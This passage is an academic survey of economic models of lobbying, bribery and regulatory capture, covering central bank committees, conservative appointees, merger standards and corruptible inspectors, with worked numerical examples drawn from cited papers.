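Payments to the overseer don't necessarily lead to a bad outcome. If everyone affected could pay equally well, the overseer would minimise their combined losses. Chortareas and Miller describe a model by Dixit and Jensen in which all the governments of a monetary union offer contracts to the central banker. If the banker cares only about these rewards, policy is a weighted average of what the countries want, and no other policy would help one country without hurting another. But wage earners, savers and consumers are too numerous and badly organised to offer such payments, so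 the overseer takes their losses into account only to the extent that it already cares about them.

### Lobbying a committee

*Monetary Committee Size and Special Interest Influence* (Colla De Robertis, 2012) extended the theory from a single banker to a committee of N members, where N is at least two. Each of L lobbies offers each member a schedule of payments that depend on the inflation rate the member proposes. The public forms its expectations, then the committee sees the shock and the members propose their rates. The committee adopts a weighted average of the proposals.

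Policy turns out to be what a single banker would choose whose weight on output is the plain average of the weights of all the members and all the lobbies. If the members all have weight d and the lobbies have an average weight of B, the effective weight is

(Nd + LB)/(N + L).

A larger committee is harder to sway because a lobby has to pay every member. Any member left out could change their own proposal and pull the average back. With one lobby of weight 2 and members of weight 0.5, a committee of three has an effective weight of 0.88, and a committee of nine has 0.65. This protection depends on averaging the proposals. If a committee votes by majority, a lobby could concentrate its money on the members it needs for a majority.

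Colla De Robertis has two lobbies in mind, the financial sector and politicians. The financial sector dislikes inflation because banks borrow short-term and lend long-term, so they lose when prices rise unexpectedly. Politicians want more output and jobs. If the two lobbies together care more about output than the committee does, a larger committee brings lower and steadier inflation but less steady output. That suits a society that strongly dislikes inflation but may not suit others. If the lobbies are on average stricter on inflation than the committee, adding members raises inflation.

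To test the model, Colla De Robertis collected data on 59 countries that reformed their central bank laws between 1980 and 2010 and set monetary policy by committee. The committees ranged from 3 members in Iceland to 15 in Egypt and South Africa, and averaged 8. Inflation averaged 158% before the reforms and 10% after. Inflation fell more, relative to its later rate, in countries that had larger committees after the reform.

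The author warns against reading this as proof that large committees lower inflation. One test followed each country over time and found inflation about 0.55 percentage points lower for each additional member, or 0.36 points after allowing for inflation targeting. But it counted every committee as having one member before the reform and its full legal size afterwards, although some countries probably had committees all along. The test may therefore only show that inflation fell after reforms. The comparison between countries avoids this problem, but high inflation may lead to large committees. An extra 100 percentage points of inflation before the reform went with 0.2 to 0.3 more members after it, and countries with very high inflation also had the furthest to fall.

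Probably the most damaging result, reported in a footnote, is that committee size had no significant relation to inflation after the reform when Colla De Robertis did not compare it with the earlier rate. The theory predicts lower inflation under larger committees, not just larger falls. The data also contain no direct measure of lobbying, so even a firm correlation could have come from some other advantage of committees. Adding members may also stop helping beyond some size, since Colla De Robertis cites work by Berger and Nitsch in which inflation was lowest with committees of seven to ten members.

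### How much strictness would offset a lobby

Colla De Robertis concludes that a society may do better with a committee of conservatives than with a single conservative banker, but does not calculate how conservative the members should be. Combining the averaging result with Rogoff's gives an answer. Let w be the outsiders' share of influence and B their weight on output, so that the effective weight is (1 − w)d + wB. In the example used for Rogoff's model, society wants this to equal 0.53. It should therefore appoint a banker with

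d = (0.53 − wB)/(1 − w).

The table takes outsiders who care twice as much about output as society does (B = 2).

| Outsiders' share of influence (w) | Banker to appoint (d) | Society's loss | Society's loss if it appoints d = 0.53 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| 0.3 | 0 (still too lenient) | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 (still too lenient) | 2.00 | 2.31 |

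Appointing a stricter banker can cancel the lobby's influence completely until that influence, w, exceeds 0.53/2, or about 0.27. Beyond that, no banker is strict enough, because nobody can put less than zero weight on output. The damage is slight just past the limit. When outsiders have half the influence, the best banker available is one who cares only about prices, who was the worst choice in Rogoff's example without lobbying. Even this banker gives society a loss of 2.00, the same as an honest banker with society's own tastes.

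Enlarging the committee reduces w. If one lobby has a weight of 2 and as much influence as each member, one or two members can't bring the effective weight down to 0.53, however strict they are. Three members can if each has a weight of 0.04, which is close to fanatical. Five members would each need a weight of 0.24, and nine would each need 0.37.

The formula works only if the principal knows how much influence outsiders have. A government that expects w to be 0.2 and appoints a banker with a weight of 0.16 will have a loss of 2.04 if nobody lobbies, slightly more than under a banker with society's tastes. A principal who is unsure does better to correct less for outside influence. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, and wage setters can see which it is. Average influence is still 0.2, but the best banker now has a weight of about 0.37.

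The recommended banker also depends on what the outsiders want. If a lobby of bankers who care only about inflation (B = 0) had a fifth of the influence, the recommended banker would be more lenient, at 0.66. The formula also assumes that everybody has the same target for output and differs only in how much they care about reaching it. If the lobby in the table wants output twice as far above normal as society does, and w is 0.2, the recommended banker still handles shocks as intended, but average inflation is 0.93 instead of 0.53 and the loss rises to 2.03.

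The limit on compensation depends on how the model defines strictness. In Colla De Robertis's model everyone puts a weight of 1 on inflation, so a stricter banker is one who cares less about output. A banker who hated inflation more intensely would also be harder to bribe. If the banker's weight on output stays at society's level and the weight on inflation rises instead, the limit disappears. With w at 0.2, a banker who minds inflation 2.6 times as much as society does would be enough, and with w at 0.5 it would take 4.7 times. Whether strictness can always compensate therefore depends on how much a strict candidate cares about the job compared with money, which the candidate's published opinions on policy may not reveal.

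These losses exclude the payments themselves, which is reasonable if a bribe only transfers money. It is less reasonable if people spend real resources arranging and hiding the bribe, because a lobby has to pay a stricter banker more for the same policy. Strictness can also have political drawbacks. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) argue that a strongly anti-inflationary central bank makes voters more tolerant of incompetent governments. Voters expect a government they know to be incompetent to cause inflation, and a strict bank limits that damage. An untried challenger might be good or bad, and a strict bank will do little to soften the resulting economic swings, so cautious voters keep the incumbent.

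### Pressure on regulators

A regulator can also give way to an industry without being offered anything, because resisting is unpleasant. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews the theory and adds a model. In the model, a legislature wants regulation of strength x_C, the regulator wants x_A, and the industry wants none. The regulator proposes a rule, which the industry then weakens through testimony, public campaigns or lawsuits. This effort becomes more expensive as the industry does more of it, and a parameter α measures how expensive it is. Each unit of weakening also imposes a burden of β on the regulator.

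The regulator sees the industry's response coming and asks for more than it wants. If β were zero, this padding would cancel the lobbying exactly and the final rule would have strength x_A. Since resisting does cost the regulator something, the final strength is

x_A − β/(2α).

The best regulator for the legislature is therefore stricter than the legislature by β/(2α). Suppose α = 1, β = 0.6, the legislature wants a strength of 1, and there are no outside shocks. A regulator who also wants 1 proposes 1.4, and the industry gets that lowered to 0.7. A regulator who wants 1.3 proposes 2, and the industry gets that lowered to 1, which is what the legislature wanted. The "ally principle" in political science, that a politician should delegate to someone with the same views, fails here.

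In this model pressure subtracts a fixed amount from the regulator's wishes, whereas Colla De Robertis's model averages the two. So appointing a strict enough regulator could offset any level of pressure. The legislature could also reduce β, for example by paying for officials' legal defence, and would then need a less strict regulator.

If β is at least 2αx_A, the regulator proposes no effective regulation and the industry doesn't need to lobby. Groll and O'Halloran suggest this as a definition of capture, since the threat of opposition is enough to deter the regulator. Measuring capture by an industry's lobbying spending would therefore miss the worst case.

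The legislature itself may not want to resist the industry. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, the industry can also offer the legislature campaign contributions. If the legislature cares about contributions as much as about policy, it writes a default rule half as strict as it otherwise would. Such a legislature has little reason to look for an overseer who would undo its bargain with the industry.

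Other work in Groll and O'Halloran's review gives reasons to be cautious about strict regulators. Regulators often depend on the industry for technical information. The political scientists Gailmard and Patty argue that an agency may become partly captured because the industry shares what it knows only with an agency whose aims are fairly close to its own. If so, a very strict regulator resists pressure better but knows less about what it regulates. In a model by Sloof, politicians may knowingly delegate to a biased official because the lobbying that follows is more informative. The benefit of making an overseer stricter to offset pressure has to be weighed against the information it would lose, which the simple formulas leave out.

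### Independence as a partial substitute

A principal can also shield the overseer. In the model of Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, policy minimises a weighted average of the central bank's loss and society's. The weight on the bank's loss, γ, represents its independence. If the banker puts an additional weight of ε on inflation, γ and ε affect policy only through their product, γε, so an independent bank with a moderately strict banker can produce the same policy as a less independent bank with a very strict one.

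In the running example, γε has to be about 0.89. A fully independent banker should put 1.9 times as much weight on inflation as society does, a half-independent one 2.8 times as much, and one with a fifth of the influence 5.4 times as much. This weight has no upper limit in the model, so a strict enough banker can make up for any lack of independence unless it is complete. The model's government shares society's preferences, but a government that wanted higher output before an election would push harder, and the banker would have to be stricter still.

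In *Inflation, Government Transfers, and Optimal Central Bank Independence* (2005), Weymark also finds that independence and conservatism can replace each other, but that some independence is always necessary. Partial independence can be best, and in some circumstances the government should even appoint a liberal banker. Where many combinations work equally well, Hallett and Weymark prefer full independence because it makes policy most transparent (*Independence Before Conservatism*, 2002). In *The trade-off between central bank independence and conservatism* (2008), Eijffinger and Hoeberichts warn politicians that trying to weaken the European Central Bank's independence will only make it more conservative.

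The trade-off between independence and strictness may not hold when the banker's output target is uncertain. Hefeker and Zimmer's *Central Bank Independence and Conservatism under Uncertainty* (2011) models a banker whose target varies unpredictably, perhaps because the bank misjudges how much the economy can produce. These variations affect policy more when the bank is more independent. A stricter banker puts more weight on inflation, where the target is clear, and so relies less on the uncertain output target. When the uncertainty is large, a more independent bank therefore needs a stricter banker. The model has no inflation bias, so strictness serves only to make the bank's behaviour steadier.

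An overseer protected from politicians can still be influenced by interest groups. *The Benefits of Central Bank's Political Independence* (Gabillon and Martimort, 2004) examines this case, and *Monetary Policy Capture and Political Stabilization* (Salsano, 2020) sets out the model in detail. Two parties compete for office, and the left-wing party is keener on surprise inflation. The central banker and the financial sector learn whether the economy is doing badly, but the government does not. If the government received bad news, it would choose higher inflation, which hurts the financial sector, so the sector would like to pay the banker to hide the news. To prevent this, the government must reward an honest report at least as well as the financial sector would reward concealment.

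A banker who belongs to a party holds the post only if that party wins, so any corrupt deal has to wait until after the election. An independent banker stays whoever wins and can make a deal beforehand that covers both results. The early deal makes bribery more efficient because it can even out the payments, and a large secret payment loses a greater share of its value in the transfer than a small one. Suppose a bribe of t is worth 0.9t − 0.25t² to the banker, and the financial sector would pay 0.2 if the right wins and 1.0 if the left wins. If the parties have equal chances, these bribes are worth 0.41 to the banker on average. A flat payment of 0.6, agreed in advance, costs the sector the same on average but is worth 0.45 to the banker.

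The government therefore has to pay an independent banker more to stay honest. But the two parties' inflation policies move closer together, and policy changes less when power changes hands. Gabillon and Martimort found that this benefit always outweighs the extra cost. In Salsano's extension, voters compare the parties' policies before they choose, which brings the policies even closer.

These results favour independence but have little bearing on strictness. The banker in Gabillon and Martimort's model cares only about income, so it makes no difference whether the government appoints a hawk or a dove. If real overseers are like this, a principal should focus on pay and on making secret payments harder. The lobby in the model also wants less inflation than the public interest requires, so if the banker did care about inflation, the government would want someone more lenient.

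### When a lobby outbids the government

The government might offer a central banker who responds to money a contract like Walsh's, which charges the banker for each unit of inflation. Chortareas and Miller modelled a lobby that wants higher output and makes a competing offer, a reward that rises with output. The lobby sets its reward high enough to cancel the government's penalty, so average inflation is the same as if the government had offered no contract.

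The lobby gains nothing from this, because expected inflation does not raise output, and Chortareas and Miller acknowledge that the banker never collects the lobby's reward. They defend the assumption as standard in this kind of model, where governments also aim for output that they cannot achieve. Their banker serves only one term, but a banker with a longer career would have reason to stop believing in the reward.

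If the lobby rewards inflation directly instead of output, inflation depends on how much the government and the lobby each care about what their contracts cost them. Suppose the banker would produce inflation of 1 without any contract and the lobby wants 2. If only the lobby cares about cost, inflation is 0. If only the government does, it is 2. If both care as much as the model allows, it is 1, the same as with no contract.

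The government and the private group each raise their penalty or reward in response to the other's. The fixed part of the banker's pay has to rise as well, or the banker would end up owing money. The government is more likely to reach a limit first, because voters may not accept an enormous salary for a central banker, while a private group faces no such limit. Chortareas and Miller conclude that a contract should target the bias that the government fears. If the danger is a banker who is too eager to raise output, the contract should penalise that as well as the resulting inflation.

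### Which standard for merger control?

Competition authorities also have to decide how strict to be when two firms want to merge. They can count everyone's gains and losses, including company profits, or only those of consumers. The consumer standard is stricter. It leaves out profits, which are part of society's income, but firms lobby competition authorities much more than consumers do. Neven and Röller (2000), in *Consumer Surplus vs. Welfare Standard in a Political Economy Model*, asked whether ignoring profits could offset this imbalance in lobbying. They noted that European merger law was concerned with consumers, and that American law leaned the same way.

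In one model of merger control, firms, but not consumers, can offer the authority favours that depend on its decision. Only part of what the firms spend influences the authority. The rest is wasted because a closely watched official can't take cash, so firms have to use expensive lunches or the promise of a job instead. The more efficient a merger makes the firms, the more profit they earn from it and the less consumers lose.

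The following example uses invented figures and assumes that half of the firms' spending reaches the authority. The last three columns show the net benefit to society under each standard, after subtracting the waste. A zero means the authority blocks the merger.

| Merger | Firms' gain | Consumers' loss | Net benefit without lobbying | Total-welfare standard | Profits count half | Consumer standard |
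|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 10 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 7 | +3 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 4 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +4 |

Merger A is so harmful that the firms can't afford to get it approved under any standard. Merger B would lower total welfare by 2, and under the total-welfare standard the firms offset this by spending 4, half of which reaches the authority. Society loses 2 from the merger and another 2 in waste. The consumer standard rightly blocks B, but it also blocks C, which would have been worth allowing. For C, the firms would need to offset a consumer loss of 7, but even if they spent their whole gain of 10, only 5 would reach the authority. They can afford to get D approved under the consumer standard, but they waste 4 in doing so.

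Lobbying therefore does harm under the total-welfare standard but some good under the consumer standard, where it restores part of the weight that the authority is not allowed to give profits. Mergers efficient enough to lower prices go through under both standards. Competitors may lobby against these mergers because lower prices hurt them, but in the model the merging firms can always outbid them.

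The consumer standard works better if most proposals resemble B, and the total-welfare standard does if most resemble C and D. (One passage in the 2000 paper gives the consumer standard as the better one in both cases, evidently by mistake.) Neven and Röller compare only these two standards because they think anything in between would be hard to apply. In the example, counting profits at half their value does better than either. Lobbying makes up for the other half, so the authority makes the right decision on all four mergers, and society gains 9 in total, compared with 7 under the total-welfare standard and 4 under the consumer standard. This is the compensating formula again, except that some money is wasted, because the authority gets C right only after the firms have spent 4 on persuading it, and half of that is lost.

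In the published version, *Consumer surplus vs. welfare standard in a political economy model* (2005), Neven and Röller list four conditions that favour the consumer standard: efficient lobbying, weak accountability, large mergers, and profits that rise steeply with merger size. Larger mergers harm consumers more and leave the firms more money to spend on getting approval. Efficient lobbying favours the consumer standard because less of the firms' spending is wasted and because firms can win approval for more of the good mergers that the standard would otherwise block. If 80% of their spending reached the authority instead of 50%, merger C would go through under the consumer standard, and the total-welfare standard's lead across the four mergers would shrink from 3 to 0.25.

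Under the total-welfare standard, transparency stops some bad mergers but makes firms waste more on those they still get through, so its overall effect is unclear. Under the consumer standard it does harm, because it obstructs lobbying that would have corrected the authority's decisions. That conclusion depends on the assumption that lobbying pushes the authority towards the right answer. The more cautious practical advice in the 2000 paper is that the European Union should perhaps not move to a total-welfare standard unless it first makes its merger procedures much more transparent.

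## Models in which inspectors can be bribed to overlook violations

An inspector who finds a factory dumping waste in a river can either report it or take a bribe and keep quiet, whereas a central banker can adjust policy slightly in a lobby's favour. The government can seldom choose each inspector as carefully as it chooses a central banker, but it writes the rule and sets the fine, and both affect how large a bribe a corrupt inspector can demand.

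### The fine and the bribe

Suppose the factory faces a fine of F, and an inspector who takes a bribe faces an expected punishment of R, which is the penalty multiplied by its probability. The factory will pay up to F to avoid the fine, and the inspector will accept anything above R, so a deal benefits both whenever F exceeds R. If they bargain equally well, the bribe is (F + R)/2.

Let R be 50. If the fine is 40, no bribe that the factory would pay is worth the inspector's risk, so the factory pays the fine to the state. If the fine is 100, the factory instead pays the inspector a bribe of 75, which leaves the inspector 25 better off after allowing for the risk, and the state receives nothing. The higher fine still deters pollution better, because the factory pays nearly twice as much as it did under the lower one. Anyone who looked only at the state's revenue from fines might wrongly conclude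 that factories had stopped polluting.

Above 50, each extra unit of fine adds only half a unit to what a violator pays. The state can make up for this by setting the fine at 150, which produces a bribe of 100. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, find limits to this remedy. A fine can't exceed what the offender owns, and in their main model the best fine is already that high, because it is cheaper to impose a large fine rarely than a small one often. Even where the fine can rise, raising it may be a mistake if some offenders never bribe anyone, because a factory that meets an honest inspector would pay the full 150.

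### Inspectors who threaten the innocent

A corrupt inspector can also extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them. This weakens deterrence, which depends on the difference between what people expect to pay if they commit an offence and what they expect to pay if they don't. Extortion raises the second amount and so narrows the difference.

Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which an offence does $1,500 of harm and people's gains from committing it are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. Everyone owns $10,000, and the fine is the same amount. When inspectors bargain, they get 70% of whatever there is to split. An innocent person is 30% as likely to be at an inspector's mercy as an offender is to be caught. Ideally, only people who gain more than the $1,500 of harm would offend.

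| | Honest inspectors | Corrupt inspectors, no controls | Corrupt inspectors, best controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching an offender | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Average payment by an offender who is caught | $10,000 | $7,000 | $7,791 |
| Gain needed to make the offence worthwhile | $1,100 | $539 | $935 |
| Social welfare per person | −$98 | −$289 | −$175 |

Without enforcement, welfare would be −$500, so even thoroughly corrupt inspectors are better than none. Extortion of innocent people accounts for $231 of the fall in welfare from $1,100 to $539, and the rest comes from offenders paying bribes that are smaller than the fine.

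The controls in the last column are fines for bribery and framing, and a reward for each offender an inspector reports. The best reward is $638, although stopping bribery would take $8,000. At $638, an inspector who frames someone just breaks even, given a 6% chance of paying a $10,000 fine. A higher reward would make the threat to frame people believable. When Polinsky and Shavell assume that inspectors are weaker bargainers and seldom have the chance to frame anyone, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery then stops, but inspectors extort $9,386 from each innocent person they can threaten. In their model, the best reward is always either just low enough to prevent framing or just high enough to prevent bribery.

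Polinsky and Shavell also reach the odd conclusion that the state should not punish extortion. If the punishment fails to deter it, innocent people bear the extra cost. If it does deter extortion, an inspector who profits from framing people will frame them instead, which is worse for the victims. Polinsky and Shavell admit that this holds only if inspectors can frame people without effort and victims know which threats are genuine. Where many inspectors are bluffing, punishing extortion could well help.

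*Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, a draft by Mishra and Mookherjee, is more optimistic because it lets the state adjust the fines. A firm can appeal against an exaggerated report at a cost of L, which it recovers if it wins. If an appeal succeeds with probability x, the inspector can exaggerate the fine by up to L(1 − x)/x before the firm prefers to appeal. With L at 20 and x at one half, a firm that owes 80 pays 100. A government that wants polluters to pay 100 should therefore set the fine at 80. If the danger is instead that inspectors understate offences, fines should rise more steeply with the amount of pollution.

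Lower fines bring in less revenue, and the state can recover the loss only by cutting inspectors' salaries, which it may be unable to do. The state might even have to pay firms that pollute little, so that firms that pollute a lot still pay noticeably more.

### Why the best standard falls as corruption rises

In *Legal Standards, Enforcement, and Corruption*, Immordino and Pagano (2010) ask how demanding a legal standard should be when the officials who enforce it are corrupt. Their first case is a product whose quality buyers can't see, such as chicken that may have been raised with hormones. Without regulation, every firm chooses the lowest quality because it can cut quality without losing customers. A government can set a minimum standard, but it has to pay inspectors to enforce it, and a stricter standard needs more enforcement because firms save more by cheating.

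The same mathematics describes pollution, where each firm's effect on the environment is too small for its customers to punish. The government maximises

u(s) − c(s) + y − e,

where s is the standard, u(s) its value to consumers, c(s) the cost to a firm of meeting it, y society's resources and e the spending on enforcement. Inspectors catch a cheating firm with probability p(e), which rises with spending but at a diminishing rate. The penalty has an upper limit, l, and the government always uses it in full. With honest inspectors, a firm complies if c(s) is no greater than p(e)l.

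Corrupt officials threaten to report every firm they inspect, guilty or not. A guilty firm would lose l if reported, so it will pay a bribe of up to l. An innocent firm could go to court, but courts are expensive and make mistakes, so it will pay up to αl to be left alone. Immordino and Pagano call α, which lies between 0 and 1, the degree of corruption. A firm now complies only if

c(s) ≤ (1 − α)p(e)l.

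All the damage in this model comes from extortion. Officials have all the bargaining power, so a cheating firm loses l whether it pays a fine or a bribe. Honest firms have to pay as well, which makes compliance less attractive. If cheating firms could bargain the bribe down, as the factory did in the first example, the effect would be similar to reducing the penalty, which also lowers the best standard.

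Suppose a standard of s costs a firm s and is worth 5s − 2s² to consumers. If enforcement were free, the ideal standard would be 1. Suppose also that the maximum penalty is 2 and that catching cheats with probability p costs 8p². Enforcing a standard of s then costs 2s²/(1 − α)², and the best standard is 1/[1 + 1/(1 − α)²]. The last column is for a government that cares only about its officials' bribes, in a society with resources of 3.

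| Degree of corruption (α) | Best standard | Spending on enforcement at the best standard | Spending needed to enforce a standard of 0.5 | Standard set by a bribe-maximising government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (no bribes to collect) |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 8.00 | 0.25 |

With honest officials, the government catches a quarter of the firms that cheat and enforces a standard of 0.5. If α rises to 0.5 and the government changes neither the standard nor its budget, no firm complies, because cheating saves a firm 0.5 and adds only 0.25 to its expected payments. The government could restore compliance by quadrupling its spending, but that is more than the standard is worth, so it does better to set a lower standard that firms will meet.

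The penalty stays at its maximum throughout, but the law requires a lower level of conduct. "Milder" here therefore means less demanding, and the government has no reason to be gentler with firms that fall short. Immordino and Pagano also find that richer societies can afford stricter standards, and that a poor society may do best with no standard if enforcement has a fixed cost. In an earlier version, they let the government spend money on watching its own officials, and potential corruption still lowered the best standard.

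### When the government wants the bribes

According to the tollbooth view, officials create regulations so that they can sell exemptions from them. If so, more corrupt countries would have stricter rules. Djankov, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer found this pattern in the procedures needed to start a company.

Immordino and Pagano test the logic by assuming that the government maximises expected bribes, p(e)αl. It wants as many inspections as possible without driving firms out of business. At low levels of corruption, the standard it chooses rises with α. Each inspection costs firms more, so they must charge higher prices to survive, and consumers will pay those prices only for a better product. At high levels, the standard falls as α rises, because honest firms already pay so much in bribes that they would rather cheat than meet a demanding standard.

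In the example, the standard peaks at about 0.26 when α is just under 0.78, then falls to 0.12 when α is 0.79. At 0.8 the market disappears, since no consumer would pay a price that covers the bribes. The bribe-maximising government is more lenient than the public-spirited one when α is 0.25 or 0.5, and much stricter when α is 0.75. A strict rulebook in a corrupt country may therefore come from a government that wants the bribes, but a lax one doesn't show that the government is honest.

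*Design and Enforcement of Legal Standards*, a 2003 draft by Immordino and Pagano, assumes a government that values both public welfare and bribes. In the model, among governments that collect bribes, those that value them more set stricter standards, as the tollbooth view predicts. The later result is less clear-cut.

### Evidence from environmental rules

Immordino and Pagano compared environmental regulation across countries using two indicators from World Economic Forum surveys. They measured corruption with Transparency International's 1999 index of perceived corruption, rescaled so that 10 is the most corrupt. The first indicator, environmental governance, runs from roughly −2 to 2. Among 66 countries, each additional point of corruption was associated with a score 0.21 lower, after allowing for income per head. The second is how high a priority respondents thought their country gave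 to complying with environmental agreements. Among 56 countries, each additional point of corruption was associated with a score 0.27 lower on this measure.

Causation might also run from regulation to corruption, since strict rules create opportunities for bribes. A second set of estimates addressed this by using only the variation in corruption predicted by schooling, civil rights, latitude and religion. The estimates became −0.33 and −0.30, in smaller samples of 49 and 46 countries. There was no sign that standards first rise and then fall with corruption, as they would if governments maximised bribes. Higher income went with stricter regulation in the simple comparisons, but its effect was no longer statistically significant in the second set of estimates.

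These figures support the model less strongly than they seem to. The environmental governance indicator includes how consistently a country enforces its regulations, so corrupt inspectors would lower the score even if the written standards were the same everywhere. Schooling and civil rights may affect environmental policy directly, for example by making voters care more about pollution, and if so, they can't be used to isolate the effect of corruption. Another explanation, also raised in the paper, is that producers in corrupt countries may lobby successfully for weaker rules. These data can't distinguish a government that sets weaker standards because its inspectors are corrupt from one that polluters have captured.

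The results also conflict with evidence that more corrupt countries had more rules for starting a company. Immordino and Pagano suggest that environmental policy differs because treaties restrain self-interested governments and because the field is too new to have inherited much regulation from colonial rulers or foreign models. These explanations are plausible, but they did not test them.

### Why corrupt inspectors narrow the range of fines

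Most laws impose larger fines for worse offences, which gives offenders a reason to choose the lesser one. In *Norm Flexibility and Private Initiative*, Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2006) examine how far a legislature can rely on such graduated fines when inspectors may misreport how bad an offence was. Their example is a biotech company that can sell traditional seeds or invest in developing genetically modified ones. The new seeds may be beneficial or harmful, and if they are harmful, the company can choose a safer, less profitable variety or a more dangerous one.

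If inspectors are honest, the range of fines should be as wide as possible. Suppose the law allows fines from 10 to 100. If inspected, a company that sells the safer variety of seed pays 10 and one that sells the most dangerous pays 100, a difference of 90. Now suppose inspectors will report any offence as the mildest one for a bribe of 30. The company that sells the most dangerous seed can then pay the fine of 10 plus the bribe, which reduces the difference to 30. However wide the legal range, this difference can't exceed the smallest bribe that an inspector will accept.

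The legislature then has to tolerate a more dangerous variety that it could otherwise have prevented. If harm is likely enough, the legislature should also raise the minimum fine, here to 70. A company still pays 30 more for the extra danger, but it now pays at least 70 if its seeds turn out to be harmful, so it has less reason to develop them at all. The more easily inspectors take bribes, the higher the minimum fine should be and the narrower the range of fines.

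This is an exception to the idea that corruption calls for milder law, since the penalty for minor offences goes up. The drawback is that the company also does less research that might have been beneficial. Where harm is less likely, Immordino and colleagues keep the minimum fine low, and where it is very unlikely they would not regulate the new products. They also assume that inspectors can understate an offence but never exaggerate it, which leaves out the extortion that Immordino and Pagano's results depend on.

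### Rewarding disclosure or reducing the stakes

All these arguments take the inspector's price as given and adjust the rule to it, but a government can also change the price. The theory of how to do so goes back to *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), the working paper behind an influential 1986 article. The working paper studies an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. In one example, a production engineer samples the pieces a worker makes and reports how many are faulty.

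Supervision is easy if the worker can't secretly reward the engineer who inspects the work. The principal pays the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and pays the worker less when the report is bad. This arrangement fails once secret rewards are possible, because the worker gains from a good report and can share that gain with the engineer, who loses nothing by giving one. Paying the engineer less for bad reports only adds to the reasons for hiding faults. If the principal has no other information about the quality of the work, the engineer's reports become worthless and there is no point in employing an engineer.

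Secret rewards need not be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found in studies of French public organisations that foremen mostly sided with their employees and gave managers little reliable information about their own workshops. Tirole concludes that organisations protect themselves by limiting how much any worker's pay depends on a supervisor's judgement, relying on impersonal rules, and not keeping the same supervisor over the same people for long.

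Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the argument to regulated industries in 1991. Suppose a water company has costs of 80 but could plausibly claim costs of 100, and the regulator finds evidence of the true figure. If the regulator hides the evidence, the company can charge customers as though its costs were 100 and keep the extra 20, so it would spend up to 20 on favours to keep the regulator silent. If half the value of those favours is lost before it reaches the regulator, as in the merger example, they are worth at most 10 to the regulator. The government can match that by paying the regulator 10 for disclosing the evidence.

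It can also reduce what the company gains from concealment. If the pricing formula lets the company keep only a quarter of the gap between its allowed and actual costs, concealment is worth 5 to the company, and a reward of 2.5 is enough. But the company would also keep only a quarter of any savings from working more efficiently, so it would try less hard to save. Immordino and colleagues summarise the theory as giving the agent, here the company, weaker incentives so that there is less to collude over.

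The government can thus set the strictness of the rule separately from the overseer's incentives. In the first example, a fine of 100 led to bribery because the inspector risked only 50 by accepting a bribe. The government can lower the fine to 50, or it can keep the fine and pay the inspector 50 for each violation reported. With the reward, an inspector who takes a bribe gives up 50 and still risks punishment, so he would want at least 100, the most the factory would pay. Violators pay the state 50 if the fine is lowered and 100 if the inspector is rewarded. Softening the rule is therefore a substitute for paying the overseer properly, and is less necessary when the government can afford the reward. However, the reward has to go only to inspectors with real evidence, or it will encourage the framing that worried Polinsky and Shavell.

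### Should the state ever tolerate bribery?

Inspectors also have to look for violations, and an inspector on a fixed salary has nothing to gain by looking hard except bribes. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied how to pay an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and found that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution.

The first example can produce this result. Suppose an inspector catches 1% of violations for each unit of profit from a catch. With a fine of 100 and an expected punishment of 50 for the inspector, the bribe is 75 and the inspector's profit is 25. The inspector therefore catches 25% of violations, and a polluter expects to pay 18.75 per violation. If the expected punishment rises to 60, the bribe rises to 80, but the inspector's profit falls to 20. The inspector then catches only 20% of violations, and the polluter expects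 to pay 16.

*VI. Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013) summarises Mookherjee and Png's model, in which small increases in the inspector's reward or penalty may only raise the bribe. Corruption stops only when the increase is large enough that the inspector would demand more than the factory would pay. Penalising the factory for offering a bribe lowers the bribe. In the paper's example, an expected penalty of 20 on the factory cuts the bribe from 75 to 65, but it also cuts the inspector's profit to 15, so the inspector searches less hard for violations.

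Mookherjee and Png nonetheless conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. In the example, the state could combine a reward of 25 with an expected punishment of 75. The inspector would then need at least 100 to keep quiet, so bribery stops. The inspector still gains 25 from catching a violator and so works as hard as under the original bribes. But each violator caught now pays the state 100, of which only 25 goes to the inspector, and a polluter expects to pay 25. Polinsky and Shavell point out that Mookherjee and Png's conclusion assumes no upper limit on fines.

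Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues for tolerating some collusion. A revolving door means that regulators later take jobs in the industry they regulated. Regulators who hope for such jobs may study the industry more carefully, which also makes them better at regulating it, and they may regulate more aggressively to show firms how capable they are. The prospect of a secret deal can also help, because it makes the regulator look harder for evidence. Che adds that such deals sometimes fall through, in which case the extra effort benefits the public.

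Che's argument is strongest where the government can't pay for results, perhaps because civil service rules forbid it. A government that can offer rewards gets the same effort without losing the fines. The revolving door is harder to replace, because banning industry jobs has drawbacks. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that regulators may accept lower salaries in the hope of better-paid jobs later, and that firms benefit from their expertise. But a firm that regularly hires former regulators also shows current ones that it rewards leniency. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that allowing or refusing these jobs based on what the regulator had reported is usually more efficient than banning them all.

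### Milder rules or stricter overseers

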